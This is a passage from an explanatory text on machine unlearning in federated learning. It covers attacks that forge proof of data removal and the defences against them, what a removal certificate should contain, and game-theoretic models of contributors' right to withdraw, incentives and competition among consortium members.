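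The argument is right about proof, but a model can still provide evidence. A model that could have arisen without C may still be unlikely to have done so. B would never have reached 3 in two rounds, and hardly any network trained without a bank's invented payments would flag 80% of payments with the same mark. This is why the definition of exact removal compares probabilities. Thudi and colleagues would answer that a developer who chooses the batches can shift the probabilities too, and Zhang and colleagues later built an attack based on that idea.

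### How a dishonest provider can pass

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to deceive a data owner who uses planted marks and also repeats the logged steps. In the first, the provider edits the old log, much as Thudi and colleagues did, and changes the parameters slightly so that the model looks changed. In the second, the provider retrains without the leaver's data but chooses batches of the remaining data that push the model in the same direction as that data would have. Every step in the second log is genuine, so an auditor who repeats the steps finds no error.

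The scores below are for CIFAR-10 after the provider claimed to remove a tenth of the images. A score of 100 means the model classifies all the removed images correctly.

| What the provider did | Passes repetition of the log | Passes planted marks | Score on the removed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest retraining | Yes | Yes | 83.6 |
| Retraining with chosen batches | Yes | Yes | 82.4 to 83.8 |
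| Editing the old log | If the auditor tolerates small errors | No | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues call verification "fragile", and their method shows that a provider can pass both checks without following the agreed procedure. Their table gives less reason to worry about the model itself, because the version that passed both checks treated the removed images much as an honestly retrained model did, and the version that clearly kept the influence failed the check on the marks. They report larger benefits for the provider when the removed images were spread unevenly across the categories, but those results also varied much more from run to run.

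Several later papers defend the checks. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated honest training steps to measure how much rounding on ordinary hardware changes the results. The errors in edited logs were often several orders of magnitude larger than these rounding errors. An auditor who knows how small the rounding errors are can therefore recognise even an error of 0.000001 as a sign of forgery. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, randomly drawn examples are extremely unlikely to imitate a removed one closely.

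These replies work against edited logs but not against retraining with batches the provider has chosen, because such retraining leaves no error to find. Preventing it requires taking the choice of batches away from the provider. Wang and colleagues do this with a verifiable random function, which picks the batches in a way that everyone can check and the provider can't steer. They also have the provider prove how closely each remaining example's effect resembles that of the removed ones, because a near-copy in the remaining data could preserve the influence.

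A near-copy isn't always a sign of cheating. If two banks hold records of the same fraud, a model retrained without one bank's records will still learn about the fraud from the other's, and the bank that left has no claim to have that knowledge removed. In federated retraining, the contributors choose their own batches, so the coordinator couldn't use this attack without their help.

### What a certificate of removal should state

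*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) treats a certificate as part of any removal method and test results alone as insufficient. Outsiders can check a useful certificate, unlike Clarifai's statement about its deleted models. It names the exact files, separates evidence about the procedure from evidence about the model, and gives the tests' error rates. If it includes a claim of a proven bound, it should state $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, whether they cover a whole contributor or single records, and who confirmed that the real model meets the proof's assumptions.

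It should also list what the removal did not reach. For the bank that left the fraud project, the certificate might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | Hashes of the old version, the new version and the starting model |
| Contribution | The bank's payment records, dataset versions 1 to 4, used in rounds 1 to 200 |
| Method and standard | Full retraining by the four remaining banks; exact removal |
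| Evidence about the procedure | Signed statements from all four banks; an auditor repeated the averaging for every round and observed local training in 20 |
| Tests of the model | Mark triggered in 8 of 10 varied queries on the old version and 1 of 10 on the new one; retained data would pass this test 0.6% of the time |
| Tester | The departed bank, on its own copy; the coordinator did not know the mark |
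| Repeat test | Same result with a second mark after a short round of fine-tuning |
| Not covered | One bank's customised model, due for replacement by 1 March; a sealed backup, due for destruction on the same day |
| Responsibility | Name of the officer who signed, the date, and the duty to retrain again if an entry proves false |

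## How a right to leave changes the willingness to contribute

A bank considering the fraud project can't know what it will want in two years. If it can take its contribution back, joining is less risky, so more banks may join. But the other four banks have the same right. Any of them could leave and make the shared model worse, threaten to leave to get better terms, or use the model for two years and then leave. Whether a right to leave makes a bank more or less willing to join depends on how large the risks from the other banks are.

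### Whether joining pays

In a hypothetical example, membership is worth $6 million to a bank, but there is a 20% chance of a serious problem, such as a competitor buying the bank. If the bank's influence is still in the model when that happens, the bank loses $50 million. If the bank has no way to withdraw its influence, the expected value of joining is $6 million − 0.2 × $50 million = −$4 million, so it does not join.

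Now suppose the bank has the right to leave. Leaving costs it 10 and forfeits the gain of 6, but averts the loss of 50. The expected value of joining becomes 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so joining is worthwhile.

This assumes that the removal works. If it is real only with probability $q$, and the bank otherwise suffers the loss of 50 on top of the costs of leaving, the value is

$$V(q) = 0.8 \times 6 - 0.2\,[10 + 50(1-q)] = 2.8 - 10(1-q)$$

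Joining then pays only if $q$ is at least 0.72.

The other four banks may also leave. If each does so with 20% probability, and this bank loses 2 from each departure, its expected loss rises by 4 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.6. That raises the threshold for $q$ to 0.88.

| Who may leave | Removal always works | Works 80% of the time | Works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Only this bank | 2.8 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
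| All five banks | 1.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Each increase of 10 percentage points in $q$ is worth 1 million to each bank. If better checks on the coordinator raised $q$ from 0.6 to 0.9, five banks could together spend up to 15 million on them without losing money.

A right to leave can change the decision to join only for banks with between a 12% and a 37.5% chance of a problem. Safer banks would join without it, and riskier banks would stay out even if removal always worked. The right therefore brings in banks with riskier data, which are also more likely to leave. This could make a very safe bank worse off. For a bank with a 2% chance of a problem, membership would be worth 5 without a right to leave and about 4.1 with the right and four riskier partners, unless the additional partners improved the model enough to make up the difference.

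### Paying useful contributors to stay

When a departure would cost the others more than it would gain the leaver, they could pay the leaver to stay. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning*, worked out whom a coordinator should pay, and how much, in a game with four stages:

1. The coordinator offers a menu of contracts. Each states how much data to contribute and what reward the contributor gets.
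2. Every contributor chooses a contract, and they train the model together.
3. The contributors learn how badly the model fits their data. A poor fit suggests that a contributor's data are unusual, so the model may reveal more about it than it expected. It can now leave, but has to return the whole reward.
4. The coordinator decides which of the leavers to keep and offers them a payment. The remaining contributors then remove the others' influence by training the model further.

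The right payment for a leaver with $d$ units of data is

$$\text{payment} = \xi \ell d + \theta d \lambda \sum_k \ell_k^2 - r$$

The first term is the would-be leaver's privacy cost, which grows with the misfit $\ell$ and with how much it cares about privacy, $\xi$. The second is the cost of helping to remove the contributors who do leave, and $r$ is the reward it keeps by staying. If the privacy cost is 7, the removal work costs 1 and the reward is 5, the coordinator has to offer $7 + 1 - 5 = 3$ to keep it.

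A contributor that threatens to leave ends up no better off than if it had left, so nobody in this game gains by threatening. This is because the coordinator knows everyone's costs by stage four and makes a single final offer. But a drug company with structures that nobody else has would know how much the others need it, and could hold out for more.

The refund in stage three is essential because, as Ding and colleagues note, every contributor could otherwise join for the reward and then withdraw. A refund works when the reward is money, but in most consortia the reward is the model itself, and a former member can return one copy and keep another.

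Ding and colleagues report that, in simulations, their method cut the coordinator's costs by up to 53.91% compared with a coordinator that sets joining rewards first and considers departures only later. Compared with a coordinator that never pays anyone to stay, the saving was at most 11.59%, which is a better measure of the effect of those payments. The saving also came at the contributors' expense. Only about 14 of the 5,000 simulated contributors wanted to leave, whereas a single departure from a group of five banks removes a fifth of its members.

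In the game, a coordinator can also benefit from allowing withdrawal voluntarily. Contributors want more money to join if they can't take their data back. In most of their simulations, Ding and colleagues assumed that contributors minded the loss of privacy eight times as much without that option. The coordinator does better by allowing withdrawal, and paying less at the start, when this difference is large and removal takes little work. If removal takes a lot of work, it does better by forbidding withdrawal and paying more.

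Contributors often prefer the opposite of what suits the coordinator. The coordinator can't see contributors' true costs when it sets the rewards, so it has to overpay most contributors, and it overpays them more when costs are high.

### Withdrawing only part of the data

The contributors in the four-stage game care about money, privacy and work but not about how good the model is, which is odd for a bank that joins in order to use it. Ding, Wei and Berry (2023), in *Strategic Data Revocation in Federated Unlearning*, dropped this assumption. In their game, training has finished, and each contributor $i$ chooses the amount of data $d_i$ to leave in the model. Its payoff is

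$$U_i = \ln\Big(\sum_j d_j + \epsilon_i\Big) - \xi_i \ell_i d_i - \theta_i d_i \sum_{j \neq i}\Big(1 - \frac{d_j}{d_j^{\max}}\Big)\ell_j^2$$

The first term is the benefit from the model, which grows more slowly as everyone contributes more data. A contributor that depends less on the model has a larger $\epsilon_i$. The second term is the loss of privacy, and the third is the work of removing what the others withdraw.

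It might seem that letting contributors withdraw part of their data would keep more of it in the model, since some would otherwise withdraw everything. An invented example shows that this can go either way. Two hospitals have each contributed 10,000 scans. Removal costs them nothing, and both depend entirely on the model, so only the first two terms matter and $\epsilon_i$ is practically zero. Hospital B hardly minds about privacy and leaves all its scans in. Hospital A's choice depends on its privacy cost per thousand scans:

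| A's privacy cost | If A may withdraw any part | If A must choose all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | Leaves 6,000 scans in | Leaves 10,000 in |
| 0.077 | Leaves about 3,000 in | Leaves none in |

At the lower cost, A would like to withdraw 4,000 of its 10,000 scans but would rather leave them all in than withdraw them all. Allowing partial withdrawal therefore reduces the total from 20,000 to 16,000. At the higher cost, it raises the total from 10,000 to about 13,000. Ding and colleagues prove that allowing partial withdrawal can increase, decrease or not change both the amount of data that remains and the contributors' payoffs. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

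A consortium might therefore allow only complete withdrawals, but it can't do this for patients' data if each patient has a right to erasure.

A contributor can free-ride in this game because it still gets the first term, the benefit of the others' data, after withdrawing everything. Cutting off a leaver's access to the model can change that. In the example, hospital A would then have to weigh its privacy cost against losing the model, and withdrawal would look much less attractive.

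### When one departure leads to others

The third term in the payoff can start a chain of departures. When some contributors withdraw data, those who stay have more work to do, and a few may decide staying is no longer worth it. In a simulation with ten contributors, Ding and colleagues made one contributor's data fifty times as unusual. That contributor withdrew part of its data, and two others, which had withdrawn only part of theirs, then withdrew everything.

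If removal costs the remaining contributors nothing, the effect reverses. Each contributor gains more from its own data when others leave, so it keeps more of that data in the model. Cheap removal may therefore make a consortium more stable as well as saving money. However, the game assumes that contributors ignore their own effect on how long a removal takes. That is reasonable when there are many contributors, such as the users of a phone keyboard, but not when there are only a few, such as five banks.

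Departures can also spread, because the new model works less well for members whose data resemble the leaver's. Shao and colleagues address this problem by paying the remaining members to help with the removal. A remaining member supplies none of its data if the price is below a certain level, and all of it if the price is above a second, higher level. Members with unusual data need less money, because taking part pulls the new model towards their own data. If everyone's data are alike, as they nearly are for the five banks, any payment above the cost of the work is enough.

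Contributors in this model choose how much to help but not whether to quit, so the model doesn't predict the chain of withdrawals given as a reason for the payments. The payments also work against the interests of a bank that left to deny its rivals an advantage, because the coordinator pays partly to preserve the old model's performance on everyone's data, including the leaver's. Shao and colleagues call this "global stability" and improved it by up to 6.23%.

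### Penalties, rising offers and audits

Some newer proposals charge members for leaving instead of paying them to stay. *HermesHFL* (Sun, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) designs contracts for groups, such as news organisations or banks, that adapt a language model together and may need to leave for a while. Each contract sets a payment, a target for training quality and a penalty for requesting removal. The penalty goes into the next round's budget, so it benefits those who stay. Members who frequently leave get a worse reputation score, which the coordinator considers if they want to return.

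In tests with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, letting former members return gave better accuracy than excluding them permanently. A right to return would suit a bank whose regulator has ordered a temporary stop. But Sun and colleagues count a removal as successful once the model's predictions on the leaver's data have changed by a set amount. A model that had only become worse on that data could pass this test, so a bank that relies on it may overestimate $q$.

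In the joining calculation, a departure costs the other four banks 2 each. Suppose the leaver has to pay them 8 in total. Each bank then expects to receive 1.6 from other banks' departures and to pay 1.6 for its own, so the threshold for $q$ stays at 0.88. Such a penalty doesn't make joining more attractive by itself, but it discourages departures that are worth less to the leaver than they cost the other banks. If fewer of these occur, the threshold falls.

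A penalty for leaving is harder to justify when the contributor is an individual. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, so a hospital could hardly charge a patient for withdrawing.

*The Price of Ignorance* (Han, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to pay people to leave their data in without knowing how much each of them values privacy. A mobile phone operator announces a price per unit of data and raises it in steps until it has bought enough. At each price, users decide how much data to sell, which means giving up the right to withdraw it. In one example, a user with 9 units would sell none at a price of 2, 5 units at a price of 4 and all 9 only at a price of 20. In 5,000 simulated runs, the method achieved at least 99% of the total benefit possible if the operator knew every user's preferences and could set a personal price for each.

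Rising offers depend on having many users. A user who waits for a higher price risks that the operator will buy enough from the others and stop. A bank or drug company that the others can't replace doesn't run this risk and should wait, so rising offers suit thousands of patients much better than five companies.

All these payments and penalties take honest removal for granted. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, asked how thoroughly an operator would remove data if it might get away with less. The operator chooses the level $\varepsilon$ of a certified removal, where a smaller value is stricter. An auditor decides how many tests to run and fines the operator if any of them fails. The operator's loss of accuracy is

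$$\text{loss} = \frac{G\eta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the leaver's share of the data and $G$ depends on the model. By this formula, removing one of five equal banks costs 40,000 times as much accuracy as removing one of a thousand equal contributors. The formula comes from an upper bound for strongly convex models, so nobody should rely on the exact figure. But it suggests that a coordinator is most tempted to cheat when a large contributor leaves, and in a small consortium every contributor is large.

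Lin and colleagues found that the auditor gets better value from its spending if it announces in advance how intensively it will inspect than if it keeps this secret, because the announcement commits the auditor and the operator adapts to it. A consortium can do the same by naming the test and the fine in its contract. They also found that when deletion requests increase, the operator removes data less thoroughly and is easier to catch. The auditor can then inspect less, which saves it money but leaves departing contributors worse off.

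### What people and organisations do

Real people seem to be influenced by feeling in control at least as much as by the kind of calculation that participants in these games make. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) reports experiments in which people with more control over the publication of personal information were willing to reveal more of it, and could end up more exposed as a result.

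A right to leave could have the same effect. A bank in the joining calculation expects to gain 2.8 if it believes that removal always works, but if removal works only half the time, its expected value is −2.2. An unreliable right to leave may therefore increase contributions as long as contributors trust it, while harming those who do.

In 2021, England's health service intended to collect patients' records from their family doctors for planning and research. If patients opted out after their records were collected, the health service would have stopped adding new data but kept what it already had. More than a million people opted out of sharing their health data in June alone. In July, the government promised not to start the collection until it could also delete the records of people who opted out later. Officials evidently thought that deletion would make patients more willing to take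 part. But they promised other safeguards at the same time and postponed the collection indefinitely, so nobody could measure the effect.

For organisations, the closest evidence comes from practitioners. Barbereau and co-authors held an expert workshop on governing federated learning, then interviewed specialists. They concluded that consortia suit markets in which companies cooperate, while companies in competitive markets do better running federated learning in-house. The interviews covered governance in general, not withdrawal, but they suggest that competition may matter more than exit terms. Competition doesn't rule out a consortium, though, since the rival drug companies in the AI Structural Biology Network formed one.

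### When contributors are also competitors

A contributor in the games described so far never loses anything because another one's model improves. Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, modelled two firms that sell predictions to the same customers. All customers prefer the better model, but some care more about quality than others. If the stronger firm's model has quality $q_h$ and the weaker firm's has $q_l$, and both set their best prices, their revenues are

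$$U_h = \frac{4q_h^2(q_h - q_l)}{(4q_h - q_l)^2}, \qquad U_l = \frac{q_l q_h(q_h - q_l)}{(4q_h - q_l)^2}$$

Some example values show how much depends on the gap between them:

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger firm's revenue | Weaker firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.131 | 0.0163 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.077 | 0.0150 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.0187 |

If the firms share everything, their models become equally good, and each undercuts the other's price until neither earns anything. Even a smaller improvement can hurt both, as in the third row. Both gain in the last row, where the stronger firm's model improves and the weaker firm's model stays well behind.

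Werner and colleagues therefore propose a gradual exchange. In each round, the stronger firm improves its model first. The weaker firm may then improve its own, but only up to the point where the stronger firm's revenue would fall. Neither loses revenue by taking part, so neither has a reason to quit. For most starting points, the exchange ends at the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two firms' gains over what each would have without an agreement. The firms must report their results honestly, and the weaker one must accept that it will stay behind.

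In this model, a firm that quits stops sharing, but both firms keep the models they have. With a right to removal, a firm that quit could also take back the improvement it had given its rival. The firm whose data had helped the other more would therefore be in a stronger position in every later negotiation.

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, are much more optimistic about sharing because the firms they model don't compete on price. A hotel booking site, for instance, can't change what the hotels charge. A firm's profit is its share of customers multiplied by its precision, the probability that a visitor accepts its recommendation. As long as no firm has everyone's data, there is always a way to give every firm more data that raises all their profits.

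Their preferred contract gives the largest firm all the data and every smaller firm just enough to improve in the same proportion. Suppose the largest firm's precision is 0.6 with its own data and 0.75 with everyone's, a gain of 25%. A smaller firm at 0.4 then gets enough data to reach 0.5. The firms' market shares stay the same relative to each other, and no firm gains by claiming to have less data than it does. In tests with hotel data, sharing helped most when the prediction task was hard and the firms had similar amounts of data.

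Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume that the firms' data differ only in quantity, so a large firm's departure would hurt, but no firm would hold the only examples of anything. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (2024) also finds that competing firms do best to contribute all their information, even when others free-ride. So whether rivals should share at all seems to depend less on free-riding than on whether sharing would leave them selling the same product and competing only on price.

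### Rival AI developers

Suppose five AI developers want to jointly train a model that detects attempts to misuse their chatbots, for example to plan cyberattacks. Each developer sees only the attempts made on its own product. Because none of them sells the detector, they would lose little if a rival's detection improved, so a right to leave could well persuade a hesitant developer to join.

If rival developers trained the chatbot itself together, they would end up with nearly the same product and would probably have to cut their prices, as in Werner and colleagues' model. A right to leave would do little to make joint training attractive. It protects a developer from being trapped in the project, but the developer's main worry would be how much the project helped its rivals while it was going well.

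Even the detector project could run into hold-up, in which one party waits until the others depend on it and then demands more. Suppose one developer supplies most of the examples of a dangerous kind of attack. If it left, each of the other four would lose 5 instead of 2, or 20 in total. Once they have built the detector into their products, it could demand almost 20 to stay. Using the figures from the joining calculation, this developer would lose 16 if it left, the 10 for leaving and the 6 it forfeits. The others can ignore the threat unless the developer would gain more than 16 by leaving, which it might if its rivals had to launch new products with weaker safeguards. A developer that expected to gain that much might leave to weaken its competitors without first asking for money.

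An exit fee of 20 would cover the others' losses, and the developer would then leave only if it gained more than 36. But the fee would also apply to honest leavers, and it would reduce the original value of joining from 2.8 to −1.2. Even if removal always worked, nobody in that calculation would join if the fee were above 14. Like the cost of removal, the fee could depend on the reason for leaving, which an outside arbitrator would judge. The developers should pay the fee as a deposit at the start, because a company that has left to harm its rivals may delay paying them.

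A notice period gives the others time to collect replacement examples, which reduces both their losses and what the leaver can demand. It also leaves an honest leaver exposed to loss for longer. If a tenth of the loss of 50 occurs during the notice period, the value of joining falls from 2.8 to 1.8. If the developers instead let the leaver withdraw its data at once but remove the data's influence at the next planned retraining, the detector keeps working until then, and a sudden departure is a much weaker threat. They could also make sure at least two members supply examples of every important kind of attack, which would weaken any single member's bargaining position before a dispute began.

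Some developers may want to benefit from the joint model and then leave. *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (2023) studies participants that drop out during training to save computing and communication, which makes their data unavailable for later rounds. Some of these defections do no harm, but others leave a model that works badly for some participants. A rival could do more harm by using the finished detector to label its own data, training a private detector on those labels and then withdrawing its contribution. The other participants would still have to pay for the removal. An exit fee helps more here than a duty to delete all copies, because the others can hardly check that the copies are gone.

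Both sides therefore need independent verification, because the leaver's rivals would profit from keeping its influence and the leaver would profit from keeping the detector. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the bargain of federated learning, in which contributors supply data and computing and keep control over their data, breaks down if contributors can't check a removal. Rival developers would probably be reluctant to show an auditor how they train their models. They may be more willing if they choose the auditor together and agree on what it may inspect before any of them knows who will leave.
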